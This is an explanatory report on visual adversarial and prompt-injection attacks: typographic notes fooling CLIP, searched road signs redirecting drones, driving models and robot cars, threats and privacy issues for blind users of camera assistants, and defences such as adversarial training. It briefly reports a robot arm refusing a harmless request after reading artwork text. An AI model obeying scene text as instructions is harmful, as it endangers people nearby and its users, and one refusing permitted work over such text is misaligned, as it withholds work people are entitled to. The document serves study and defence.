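An attacker might still prefer altering a stop sign to removing it, because an altered sign affects only some cars and is hard to notice. Drivers report a missing sign and the road authority replaces it, but an altered sign that people can still read might stay up for weeks.

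## Can words in a scene mislead a system that reads them?

The altered road signs described so far needed a computed pattern, but a handwritten note can be enough to change the output of a model that has learned to read.

### Why a label can outweigh the object

CLIP was trained to match pictures with text from the internet, and that text often repeats words visible in the picture. The caption of a photographed shop, for example, may give the name over the door, so reading the sign helps the network match the two. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, one of CLIP's developers, was the first to notice that it was learning to read.

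Goh and colleagues found neurons (single units) in CLIP that respond to an idea in any form. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Its output doesn't distinguish the animal from the word. Another neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so dollar signs on a picture of a poodle made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

In the best-known demonstration, CLIP labelled an apple an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note reading "iPod", as The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and pointed out that it requires only pen and paper.

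CLIP's way of choosing a label makes the attack easier, because a note has to move the picture's vector only slightly to change the result. CLIP multiplies the similarity between the picture's vector and each label's vector by about 100, then turns the results into probabilities with softmax. If a picture of a clock has a similarity of 0.25 with "clock" and a note raises its similarity with "taxi" to 0.27, "taxi" gets 88% of the probability.

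The list of candidate labels also affects the result. If the only choices are "apple" and "iPod", neither describes an apple with a note on it, and people soon found that better-worded labels made the error much less common. So CLIP's vector did contain information about the apple, but the comparison gave the word more weight. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites work that traced the word's influence to particular attention heads in the encoder's later layers. These heads copy information from the patches containing writing into the vector that CLIP compares with the labels.

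### Handwritten notes and newer models

The apple example is now old, and later models vary widely in how easily a note misleads them. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Nine people took the pictures with different phones, indoors and outdoors. The researchers also made a copy of each picture and covered the writing in it with the note's colour, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions comes from the word.

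Across 99 CLIP-type models, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers then asked models that answer in text to choose between the object and the word on the note. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
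| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 99.1 | 52.0 |

The two LLaVA models use the same CLIP image encoder, so the larger one evidently makes better use of the same visual tokens. But larger models don't always do better. A Gemma model with 4 billion weights scored 58.1%, slightly higher than the one with 12 billion. Training data also matters, since one CLIP-type design scored from 68% to 92% on the pictures with notes, depending on the data used to train it.

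The test is harsh because it offers only two answers and the wrong one is printed in the picture. Someone who asks an app what is on the table might instead hear "a clock with a note that says taxi", which is correct. Even on this test, GPT-4o got only about 31 fewer of the 1,162 pictures right when the notes were present.

### From a wrong label to a followed instruction

A classifier that reads a word can only give a wrong label. A vision-language model can also do what the words tell it to do, which is called visual prompt injection when the words come from an image or a scene. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the model's operation as

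y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

where I is the image and p the text prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. The image encoder f_v and the text component f_t turn both into vectors of the same kind, and the language model f_l computes the answer y from all of them together. The vectors for a sign that reads "turn left" can carry much the same meaning as the typed words. Their position may show that they came from the camera, but nothing in the computation forces the language model to treat them only as information about the scene.

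Such attacks generally work because language models cannot reliably tell data from instructions, according to *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026). In a direct injection, as *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) defines it, the attacker changes the task itself, for example by breaking into the queue that sends a robot its jobs. In an indirect injection, the task stays as the user wrote it and the attacker puts text in the robot's surroundings, such as a notice on a counter, which doesn't require breaking into any computer.

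The problem is harder because some text in a scene really is an instruction, such as a road worker's board that drivers are supposed to obey. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two trials with a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy in a box, and a handwritten note said the toy's paint was still wet. The model ignored the warning and directed the arm to move the toy. In the other, a phrase in a nearby artwork led the model to raise a safety alert and refuse a harmless request. A system that ignored all writing would have avoided only the second mistake.

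### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

Burbano and colleagues tested how often a sign could change what a robot does. They assumed an attacker who knows the instructions the system gives the model, can send the model test pictures beforehand, and can put up a sign where the camera will see it. The attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software or see the model's weights. Getting the instructions is hard because companies often keep them private, although they sometimes leak.

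The researchers used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5 with 8 billion weights, in four applications:

- A drone has to make an emergency landing and choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker wants it to choose the crowded roof.
- DriveLM, a research system for driving, answers questions about the pictures from six cameras and then picks an action. The attacker wants a dangerous one, such as moving off while pedestrians are crossing.
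- CloudTrack, a system that lets a drone find a described object, looks for a police car. The attacker wants it to pick a civilian car.
- A small robotic car has another robot in its way and should stop. The attacker wants it to drive on.

The first three tests used simulated scenes or recorded street pictures with the sign added digitally, and the fourth used printed signs and a real camera. The researchers used a search to find wording and colours that worked across several views of a scene, then tried the signs on pictures that the search had not used. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced the attacker's intended output, with and without the sign.

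| Application | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| DriveLM | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| CloudTrack | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The columns without a sign are needed to interpret the others. Even without a sign, InternVL chose the attacker's action in a third of the DriveLM pictures, so the sign added only 18 percentage points there. For GPT-4o, the attack accounts for almost the whole rate. The paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5%, but the highest in its main results is 92.5%.

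GPT-4o was the more capable model but also the easier one to redirect, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. Yet it resisted the sticky notes best of all the models in the table from Westerhoff and colleagues. The different questions the models had to answer can explain both results. A note that says "taxi" is irrelevant to whether an object is a clock, and a good model can tell the note from the object, but a sign about where to go is relevant to a navigation question, so a model that reads well gives it weight. The signs were also produced by a search, while the notes carried arbitrary words.

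GPT-4o's explanations support this interpretation. In the robotic-car test, the model mentioned the robot in the way and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as a reason to think driving on was safe. In a DriveLM example, it listed the pedestrians and vehicles but chose to turn across the crossing because it treated the sign as part of the traffic signals. The model had recognised the objects correctly, so a better detector would not have helped.

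Holding up a sign often fails. With the drone and GPT-4o, signs in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time on the pictures used in the search, and optimised colours raised this to 72.8%. Colours mattered much less in CloudTrack (86.5% with plain colours and 92.0% with optimised ones). It is not fully clear why the attack works (Ismail, 2026, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*). Signs in Chinese and Spanish also redirected DriveLM in the examples shown, so bystanders might not understand a sign that redirects the model.

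The CloudTrack attack differs from the rest because the lettering labelled an ordinary car as a police car, which is closer to the apple with the note than to a command. A person looking down from a helicopter might well make the same mistake.

### From the model's answer to the vehicle's movement

Most of these figures measure the model's answers about a picture. The researchers also simulated complete drone flights, in which the model's answers decided where the drone landed and the view and light changed as it descended. Without a sign, the drone landed on the safe roof every time. With a sign on the other roof, which was strewn with debris, it landed there in 92% of the runs. The sign therefore changed what the whole system did, though only in a simulator and without a second sensor to check the model's answers.

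The hardware test is weaker evidence than "real-world" suggests. The vehicle was a small research robot, and the researchers compared photographs from its camera with and without the sign, so the rates measure the commands the model gave and may not match the collision rate. For the comparison without an attack, they removed the whole sign. A blank board of the same size would have shown more clearly how much the words contributed, though a blank board seems unlikely to make a model drive into an obstacle.

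The model in these tests also had more control than a careful designer would give it. In the simulated driving agents described earlier, a rule that compared the proposed path with the planned route blocked a steering attack. Similarly, a robot that stopped whenever a distance sensor detected something within a metre would have stayed where it was, regardless of the sign or the model's output.

Later work has tried other goals and settings. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that makes a model reason longer than it needs to, which is an attack on availability. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies attacks on models that plan how a robot handles objects.

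Hardware tests are still uncommon in much of this work. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists an injection attack on navigation agents and another that plants text in a robot's surroundings as tested only in simulation. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, researchers bypassed the camera and inserted the hostile text directly into the list of things the robot had supposedly observed. This isolates the language model's weakness but leaves out the chance that a camera would fail to read a sign.

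### Do vision-language models resist altered signs better?

There is also evidence that vision-language models are harder to fool than older recognisers. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) gave six open models extra training on three driving tasks: naming a traffic sign, deciding which way to steer to stay in the lane, and finding a car. The models needed this training, as they named only 1% to 31% of the signs correctly before it and 88% to 99% afterwards.

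The researchers trained conventional networks on the same data as the vision-language models and tested both on three published attacks absent from the training data: shadows cast on signs, patches that resemble dirt on the road, and camouflage on cars. On the signs, one conventional network fell from 94.9% to 55.8% and the other from 96.2% to 23.1%, while the vision-language models lost 8.6 to 15.8 points. The vision-language models lost less on the other two tasks, where the conventional networks lost 33 to 40 points.

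The paper's summary reports that the vision-language models' average loss in accuracy is under 8%. For models trained separately on each task, the figures in the paper's table give an average loss of about 8.7 points, and about 12.7 for signs alone. The advantage over the conventional networks is large either way.

It is less clear how the vision-language models would do against an attacker who targets them. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no attacks designed for these models, so part of their advantage may be that attacks made for other models transfer poorly to them. The models classified still images, two of the three sets came from a simulator, and no vehicle was involved. Speed is another obstacle. One model needed 851 milliseconds per answer on a server-grade processor, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 24 metres. The fastest needed 80 milliseconds, but on the same kind of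 processor, which is too large and uses too much power for most cars.

These results don't conflict with those of Burbano and colleagues, because none of the three attacks contained readable words. A shadow attack depends on how a network weighs light and edges, while a written sign works through the model's ability to read. Training on a huge range of pictures and text may well make a model both less easily fooled by shadows and more responsive to written sentences.

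LLaVA models allow a rough comparison. With extra training, models with 7 and 13 billion weights lost 16 and 11 points to shadows on signs. In the test by Westerhoff and colleagues, LLaVA 1.6 models of the same sizes lost 39 and 41 points to sticky notes. The gap is only suggestive because the versions, training and questions differ. To settle it, someone would have to test the models trained for driving with written signs. Those models answer one narrow question, such as which sign is in the picture, so an attacker has fewer outputs to choose from than with a model that plans the whole manoeuvre.

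### Apps, glasses and cars already in use

Camera assistants such as Be My AI, Gemini Live and the one in Meta's glasses meet the basic condition for visual prompt injection because they send pictures to vision-language models. Blind users most often want these tools to read text, so an app that reads a hostile notice aloud is working correctly. It fails if the notice changes its answer to a different question, because the user hears the answer but not the words that altered it. The experiments above tested models, not these products, whose added instructions and filters could make them more or less resistant. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its rates don't carry over to the models behind the apps of late 2026.

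The harm a successful injection could do depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. An injection could make an assistant that describes scenes mislead its user, and if the assistant can also place calls or send messages, an attacker could try to trigger those actions too.

Among road vehicles, Waymo's are the most similar to the systems in these experiments. A misleading board could in principle make Waymo's Gemini-based model send the driving software a bad hint. But the faster system that controls the car would still detect pedestrians with lidar and radar, and a separate check can reject an unsafe path. In the DriveLM experiments, the model's answer was the decision. Ismail likewise writes that the attack is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet.

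Most cars with sign recognition are less exposed to misleading text because they recognize only a few kinds of sign. The four that researchers drove past altered signs on the parking roof displayed only stop signs, speed limits or both, and a sentence on a board is neither. An end-to-end network such as Tesla's is harder to judge, since it could learn to respond to written signs from examples of human driving.

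Carmakers still have a good reason to build cars that can read text. Burbano and colleagues mention videos of automated vehicles struggling with road workers who use signs to direct traffic. But a car that can read a worker's sign can also read one that somebody else has put up, and the two may look identical to the camera.

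## What is exposed when a blind person relies on a camera assistant?

Someone can try to mislead the user of a camera assistant by putting up a hostile notice or altering a picture before the app describes it. Others may want to see the photographs that the assistant sends to its provider.

### Who might mislead or spy on the user

| Channel | Who could use it | To mislead | To spy |
|---|---|---|---|
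| A picture online or in a message | Anyone who can post or send it | Alter the picture so that the app describes it wrongly | Little to gain, as the attacker already has the picture |
| A label or notice in the scene | Anyone who has been there | Put up false text, or text that the model treats as an instruction | Possible if the assistant can also send messages or place calls |
| The internet connection | Someone who controls it | Change the answer on its way back | Copy the photographs (ordinary encryption prevents both unless the app has a flaw) |
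| The provider | The company, its staff and its contractors | Shape the descriptions, for instance to favour a product | Store and review pictures and recordings |
| A human helper | A volunteer or passer-by | Give a false answer | See whatever is in front of the camera |

A seller could advertise a phone with a cracked screen and alter the photograph so that apps describe the phone as undamaged. Sighted buyers would see the crack but not notice the alteration, so the trick would fool only blind buyers, and nobody else would know to warn them. Writing "no damage" in the advertisement would take no technical skill, but a careful blind buyer would check that claim with an app, and the altered photograph would make the app wrongly confirm it.

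An altered road sign can affect every passing car that runs the same software, and a crash can injure people in other vehicles. A false label on a jar usually misleads one person. But an altered picture online can mislead every blind reader whose app describes it, and an attacker who changes the provider's model affects all its users.

A blind person holding a jar can wait for a relative to come home and check it, while a car may have only a second or two to correct a mistake. The extra time helps only if there is a way to check. A driver can see a stop sign that the car has missed, but a blind person can't read the jar's label or look at a picture online. A second photograph of a false label will probably produce the same false answer, and a picture altered to fool one app may also fool another. An attack on a camera assistant will therefore probably do less harm than an attack on a car,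 but the mistake can last much longer. For example, a person misled about a medicine could take the wrong dose for weeks.

### Has anyone tested deliberate deception?

Very little research seems to test whether an attacker can deceive blind people through image descriptions, though a little-known study may have done so. Studies of blind users mostly cover accidental errors, everyday use, data sharing or privacy. For example, Chen and colleagues asked blind people to pick out unreliable claims that models had made without any interference from an attacker.

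The experiments on altered pictures and written signs measured what models output, not how often a person would be misled. To measure that, researchers would have to try the attacks on the apps people use and give the answers to blind participants doing ordinary tasks. They would need to record how often the attack changes the answer and how often the participant believes the changed answer. As a hypothetical example, if an attack changes half the answers and participants catch 40% of the false ones, it deceives them 30% of the time. Participants who expected tampering would catch more of it, so the researchers would have to keep it secret until afterwards, which raises ethical problems.

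### Private things in the picture

Privacy is much better documented. The earlier studies were done when blind people mostly sent their photographs to human helpers. *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) reports that those studies identified prescriptions, pregnancy tests, financial papers, addresses, faces and untidy rooms as sensitive content.

Sharma and colleagues asked what changes when the helper is an AI model. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they interviewed 21 blind and low-vision adults in the United States for an hour each. Fourteen were totally blind, seven had some light perception, and all already used generative AI.

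Several participants used AI to keep things private from people they knew. One had it explain a mammogram report. Otherwise, she would have had to ask her sister to ask her brother-in-law. Another, who trusted AI less than her family but more than Be My Eyes volunteers, used an app to read tax documents at night. Others made different choices. One kept medical records away from AI altogether, preferring relatives or Aira's interpreters, who are bound by confidentiality agreements.

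A blind person who uses AI to keep something private may get a less accurate answer. One participant photographed a pregnancy test, and the app said it was positive several times, then negative after more pictures. The participant was relieved, though there was no particular reason to believe the last answer over the earlier ones. A friend could have settled the question, but the participant had used AI to avoid asking anyone.

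People also share private things without meaning to. A participant who sorted his post with Seeing AI pointed out that a letter might contain something very private, and he would not know until the app had read it. Another, who shared a home, worried that her roommate's belongings might be in the background.

Blind users often need several attempts to aim the camera, and each attempt takes another picture of the room. If one picture in 50 accidentally showed something private and a user sent five a day, they would send 150 in a month. On average, about three of those would show something private, and the chance that none did would be about 5%.

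AI can also protect privacy. One participant asked Be My AI whether his apartment number was visible in a photo before sharing a version of it. However, if the number is visible, the check sends it to the provider, and if the app misses it, everyone who sees the post can read it too. Other participants uploaded documents in several parts so that a leak would expose less, or deleted files as soon as they had finished.

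One man would not let AI process photographs of a birthday dinner at an expensive restaurant because he feared losing his disability benefits. He described no case of an agency obtaining such pictures, but his worry has some basis. Insurance companies have hired private investigators to watch people who file disability claims, according to Mother Jones' *Is Meta using disabled people to promote its glasses?* (2026).

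The interviews show what people fear and how they cope, but not how often private pictures reach the wrong person. They also leave out anyone who avoids AI because of these fears.

### What the provider keeps and who looks at it

In late February 2026, the newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers in Nairobi were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses. Sama, a contractor, employed them to label the footage for training Meta's AI. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that they had seen bank cards and people undressing and having sex. Meta's software blurs faces automatically, but the workers said that some stayed visible, and a former Meta employee said the software sometimes misses faces in difficult light.

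The owners may not have known the camera was on. UploadVR explains that the glasses take a picture when someone says "Hey Meta" and asks a question that needs one, such as "What kind of plant is this?" If the glasses mishear ordinary conversation as "Hey Meta", they can take a picture that nobody asked for. A setting called Live AI can also capture video clips.

The details of individual clips come from the workers' accounts, but Meta's terms confirm that people may review the material. Meta referred the newspapers to those terms when they asked for comment, according to SAN's *You’re not the only one seeing what you record*. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, saying Sama did not meet its standards, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* also reports investigations by British and Kenyan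 regulators.

Press accounts differ on whether the owners had agreed to this. Fortune (2026) reports that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for training, and also reports a US federal lawsuit. The Decoder reports that users could not turn off the assistant's processing of their images and that Meta could share the data with third parties. Meta began to offer an opt-out for images only in September 2026, which fits The Decoder's account better.

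Owners who opt out can still ask about a menu, and Meta says it will discard the picture without anyone reviewing it. Meta can still use their audio for training and review, although owners can delete recordings manually. Engadget's *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* describes both rules. Opting out also disables some features, such as asking for a reminder about an object in view. Owners with several pairs have to change the setting on each one (Engadget, *How to stop Meta training its AI models*).

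Meta also tells users not to share sensitive information with its AI. Blind people can't reliably follow that advice, since they often photograph a piece of paper to find out what is on it.

The reporting covers owners of the glasses in general, not blind people specifically. But blind people who use image description tend to use it far more often than sighted people do, and Meta has donated more than 100,000 pairs to blind veterans, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Is Flooding the Market With Smartglasses*.

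### People who did not choose to be filmed

Anyone near the user may end up in the pictures too. Meta's glasses have a white light on the front that flashes for a photograph and blinks during video. Covering the light disables the camera on second-generation and later models, and a software update is meant to detect damage to the light. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* points out that Meta promises the light only for pictures and video saved to the owner's gallery, not every time the AI analyses what the camera captures.

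Even when the light is on, bystanders may miss it. Hamburg's data protection authority tested the first two generations and found the light hard to see in many surroundings, especially in sunshine, according to the German blog post *Wer erkannt wird* (2026), citing a report by the news organisation Correctiv. The light gives blind bystanders no warning. Meta has rejected a warning sound as impractical because it would have to be very loud for everyone nearby to hear it.

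Public anger about secret filming also affects the people who rely on the glasses. The same blog post quotes Karina Henseleit, an adviser on disability and inclusion who was born blind. Her glasses describe her reflection, including any stains on her clothes, but she is no longer sure when she should wear them. Using a phone can also raise suspicion. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues felt awkward holding up a phone to read the number of an approaching bus, because others might think he was photographing them. A shop employee became suspicious of another interviewee who kept photographing a medicine bottle.

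Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position on smart glasses, citing facial recognition and gaps in the protection of bystanders. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, answered that benefits for disabled people do not exempt the devices from EU law. Meanwhile, member states support changes to the EU's data protection law that could make it easier for companies to train AI on recordings from the glasses, including one that would remove the unconditional right to object.

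### Should an assistant say who is in the room?

Sighted people can usually see who is in a room and what they look like. An assistant could give a blind person this information by describing a face (hair, skin tone, expression) or by identifying the person by name. To identify a face, software turns it into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint, and looks for a close match among stored faceprints.

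Many objections to identifying people apply only weakly to describing them, yet developers have restricted both. One woman told Sharma and colleagues that apps would describe her photograph as "two people" without naming them or mentioning skin tone or gender. She understood the privacy concerns but found these descriptions less useful. In 2022 Microsoft stopped offering most customers software that guessed age, gender and emotion from faces, but kept it for accessibility uses such as Seeing AI.

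Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, argues for identifying people in Social Media Today's *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*. He says that blind people's most common request is to know who is in the room, meaning people they know. The feature he describes would remember only people the wearer had met and asked the glasses to remember, and would keep the data encrypted on the device. Bosworth has a commercial interest, but at least two of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed also wanted help naming the people in their photographs.

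The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to Meta in April 2026 that people wearing its smart glasses could secretly identify and stalk strangers, since the glasses look like ordinary ones. BGR's *Meta's New Smart Glasses Feature Could Be A Privacy Nightmare* reports that the ACLU listed survivors of stalking and religious minorities among those at risk, and raised the possibility of police officers wearing the glasses. Wearers can already identify strangers without Meta's help. In 2024, two Harvard students combined the glasses with PimEyes, a face-search service, and identified people on the Boston subway.

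The number of stored faces affects accuracy as well as privacy. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With 50 stored acquaintances, it would mistake a stranger for one of them about once in 20,000 encounters. With ten million stored faces, it would find about ten wrong matches for every stranger. Meta licensed software for up to ten million faceprints for internal development, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*.

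Limiting recognition to a small list of acquaintances does not fully protect strangers, because the glasses have to analyse a face before they can tell that it isn't on the list. In June 2026, WIRED found inactive code for a face-recognition feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's glasses. The code was designed to crop unrecognised faces and store them on the phone for later processing. Meta removed most of it a day after the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credits public pressure (Quintin and Alajaji, *VICTORY*, 2026). Meta has not said whether it had already planned the removal.

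MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes an internal document from May 2025 that laid out Meta's plan to offer the feature first at a conference for the blind and then to everyone. The conference release did not happen, but the plan suggests that Meta never meant the feature only as an aid for blind people. Restricting it to them would therefore answer more of the ACLU's objections than Meta's proposal does.

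Meta said in September 2026 that it had released nothing and had made no final decision, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). The lawsuit, which Meta calls meritless, alleges that the company used people's Facebook and Instagram photographs without permission to develop NameTag. A Meta patent application published in August describes settings that could let people keep their identity from being searchable, but someone who has never had a Meta account would presumably have no such settings.

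## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered pictures, has the most evidence behind it of any defence. It makes networks much harder to fool, but it also makes them make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

### Training on altered pictures

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each picture as it is. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within a set limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal in a form equivalent to

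min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every value in δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, f_θ the network with weights θ, δ the change to the picture, ε the limit on that change and L the loss. E means the average over the training pictures. The inner max is the attacker's search, usually a short run of projected gradient descent. The outer min is the usual adjustment of the weights. Because the weights keep changing, trainers must repeat the search each time they use a picture. With the common ten-step search, a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

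Researchers measure how well a defence works by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly after an attack has tried to fool it by changing each one. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two of them are versions of projected gradient descent that need no manual tuning. A third looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and the fourth changes the picture by trial and error without using the gradient. An ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 scores 0% under this test, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*).

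The best networks on the leaderboard use the method in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which suppresses small variations in the features of a network that has already had adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared these and other hardened networks with ordinary ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher ImageNet score, for a network called AdvXL, than any in Bunzel's comparison. All figures in the table are percentages of pictures labelled correctly.

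| Test set and network | Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary pictures | Under attack | Best ordinary network, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), MeanSparse | 8 of 255 levels | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), MeanSparse | 8 of 255 levels | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), MeanSparse | 4 of 255 levels | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), AdvXL | 4 of 255 levels | 83.9 | 71.0 | 91.0 |

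All four results date from 2024, so better ones may exist now. AdvXL has about a billion weights, was trained on more than a billion images, and needed about 15 times as much computing as the previous best network.

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to the training itself, because the best ordinary networks have better designs. Bunzel also compared each hardened network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

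Whether a hardened network is worth using depends on how many pictures are attacked and how much harm the resulting mistakes do. On CIFAR-10, the best hardened network gets 6.4% of ordinary pictures wrong, against 0.5% for the best ordinary network. If the ordinary network fails on every attacked picture, the hardened network makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. If a mistake caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an accidental one, the break-even point falls to about one picture in 1,300. Few road signs are likely to be adversarial, so for a car the case for adversarial training depends on how much more harm a deliberately caused error would do than an accidental one.

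More computing power will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial pictures and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. In a small test, they estimated that people's answers also differ from the original label on about 10% of the altered pictures, because the attack has changed them so much that the label no longer fits. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

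Adversarial training also works for models that describe pictures. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type image encoder on altered pictures from the start. It labelled 60.0% of altered ImageNet pictures correctly, while OpenAI's CLIP got none right. On ordinary ImageNet pictures it scored 74.8% and OpenAI's 76.6%, so the paper claims little or no loss of accuracy. The gap was wider on ObjectNet, a set of household objects seen from odd angles, where the hardened encoder scored 63.3% and OpenAI's 71.7%. ObjectNet's pictures are closer than ImageNet's to what a blind person's camera captures. The two encoders also learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

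When the researchers attacked their hardened description model, the search began to produce changes that looked like writing. The hardening had largely blocked invisible changes, and the model's ability to read was apparently easier to exploit.

### Why so many published defences failed

RobustBench's leaderboard from around 2020 includes four published defences that labelled 89% to 94% of ordinary pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than a network with no defence.

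Many defences fail because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to one of eight brightness levels before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack that relies on it fails. A tester could then conclude that the network is robust. But the rounded levels are about 36 steps apart, so a change of 8 steps pushes about 22% of the pixel values over a boundary, and each of those values then changes by the full 36 steps. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then use that gradient to attack the complete system.

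Detectors have the same problem. If a system raises an alarm when a detector's score D is high, an informed attacker searches for a picture x′ that maximises

J(x′) − λ × D(x′)

where J is the recogniser's loss and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detectors, in work that Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, cite. The detector does make the attack harder, because fewer pictures fool both networks, but a test with attackers who don't know about it cannot show how much harder.

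In 2019, Carlini and other researchers published a checklist for testing defences. It recommends designing attacks for the particular defence, using several kinds of attack and checking that each search has run long enough. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of this work. It first compares attacks that use the network's weights with attacks that do not. If the attacks without the weights do better, the gradient is probably misleading. *Auto-ART* then tests several kinds of change to the image, such as small changes to every pixel and large changes to a few, because a network can resist one kind and fail on another.

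AdvXL was trained only on small changes to every pixel. It scored 71.0% against those changes but 46.7% when the limit applied to the total change, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. The lower score was still about 13 points better than that of earlier networks.

RobustBench notes that attacks tailored to each defence take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. Its robust accuracy scores are therefore upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them.

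### Guarantees within a stated size of change

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, labels each copy and outputs the most common label. A small change to the picture cannot shift the proportions of the labels very far, so a clear majority is safe. *RRISE* (2026) gives the size of the guarantee as

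R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability of the most common label, which must be above one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. R is the limit on the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 84% of the noisy copies get the label "stop sign", then Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and R is about 0.5.

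A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, would move each value by only a third of one brightness level. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 makes a change of size about 43, far outside the guarantee.

The method is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture takes up to 100,000 noisy copies, and certifying 50,000 pictures took over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 108 seconds each. A car that processes 20 frames a second has 0.05 seconds per frame.

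Newer methods replace most of the sampling with prediction. RRISE trains a second network to estimate the probabilities and corrects its estimates so that the guarantee holds with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It also reports guarantees for a much higher share of CIFAR-10 pictures, with 81.0% at the largest change tested, against 29.2% for an earlier method. However, the method treats the network as linear near each picture. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that small networks can be far from linear even over the distance of an adversarial change, so the guarantee may depend on how good that approximation is.

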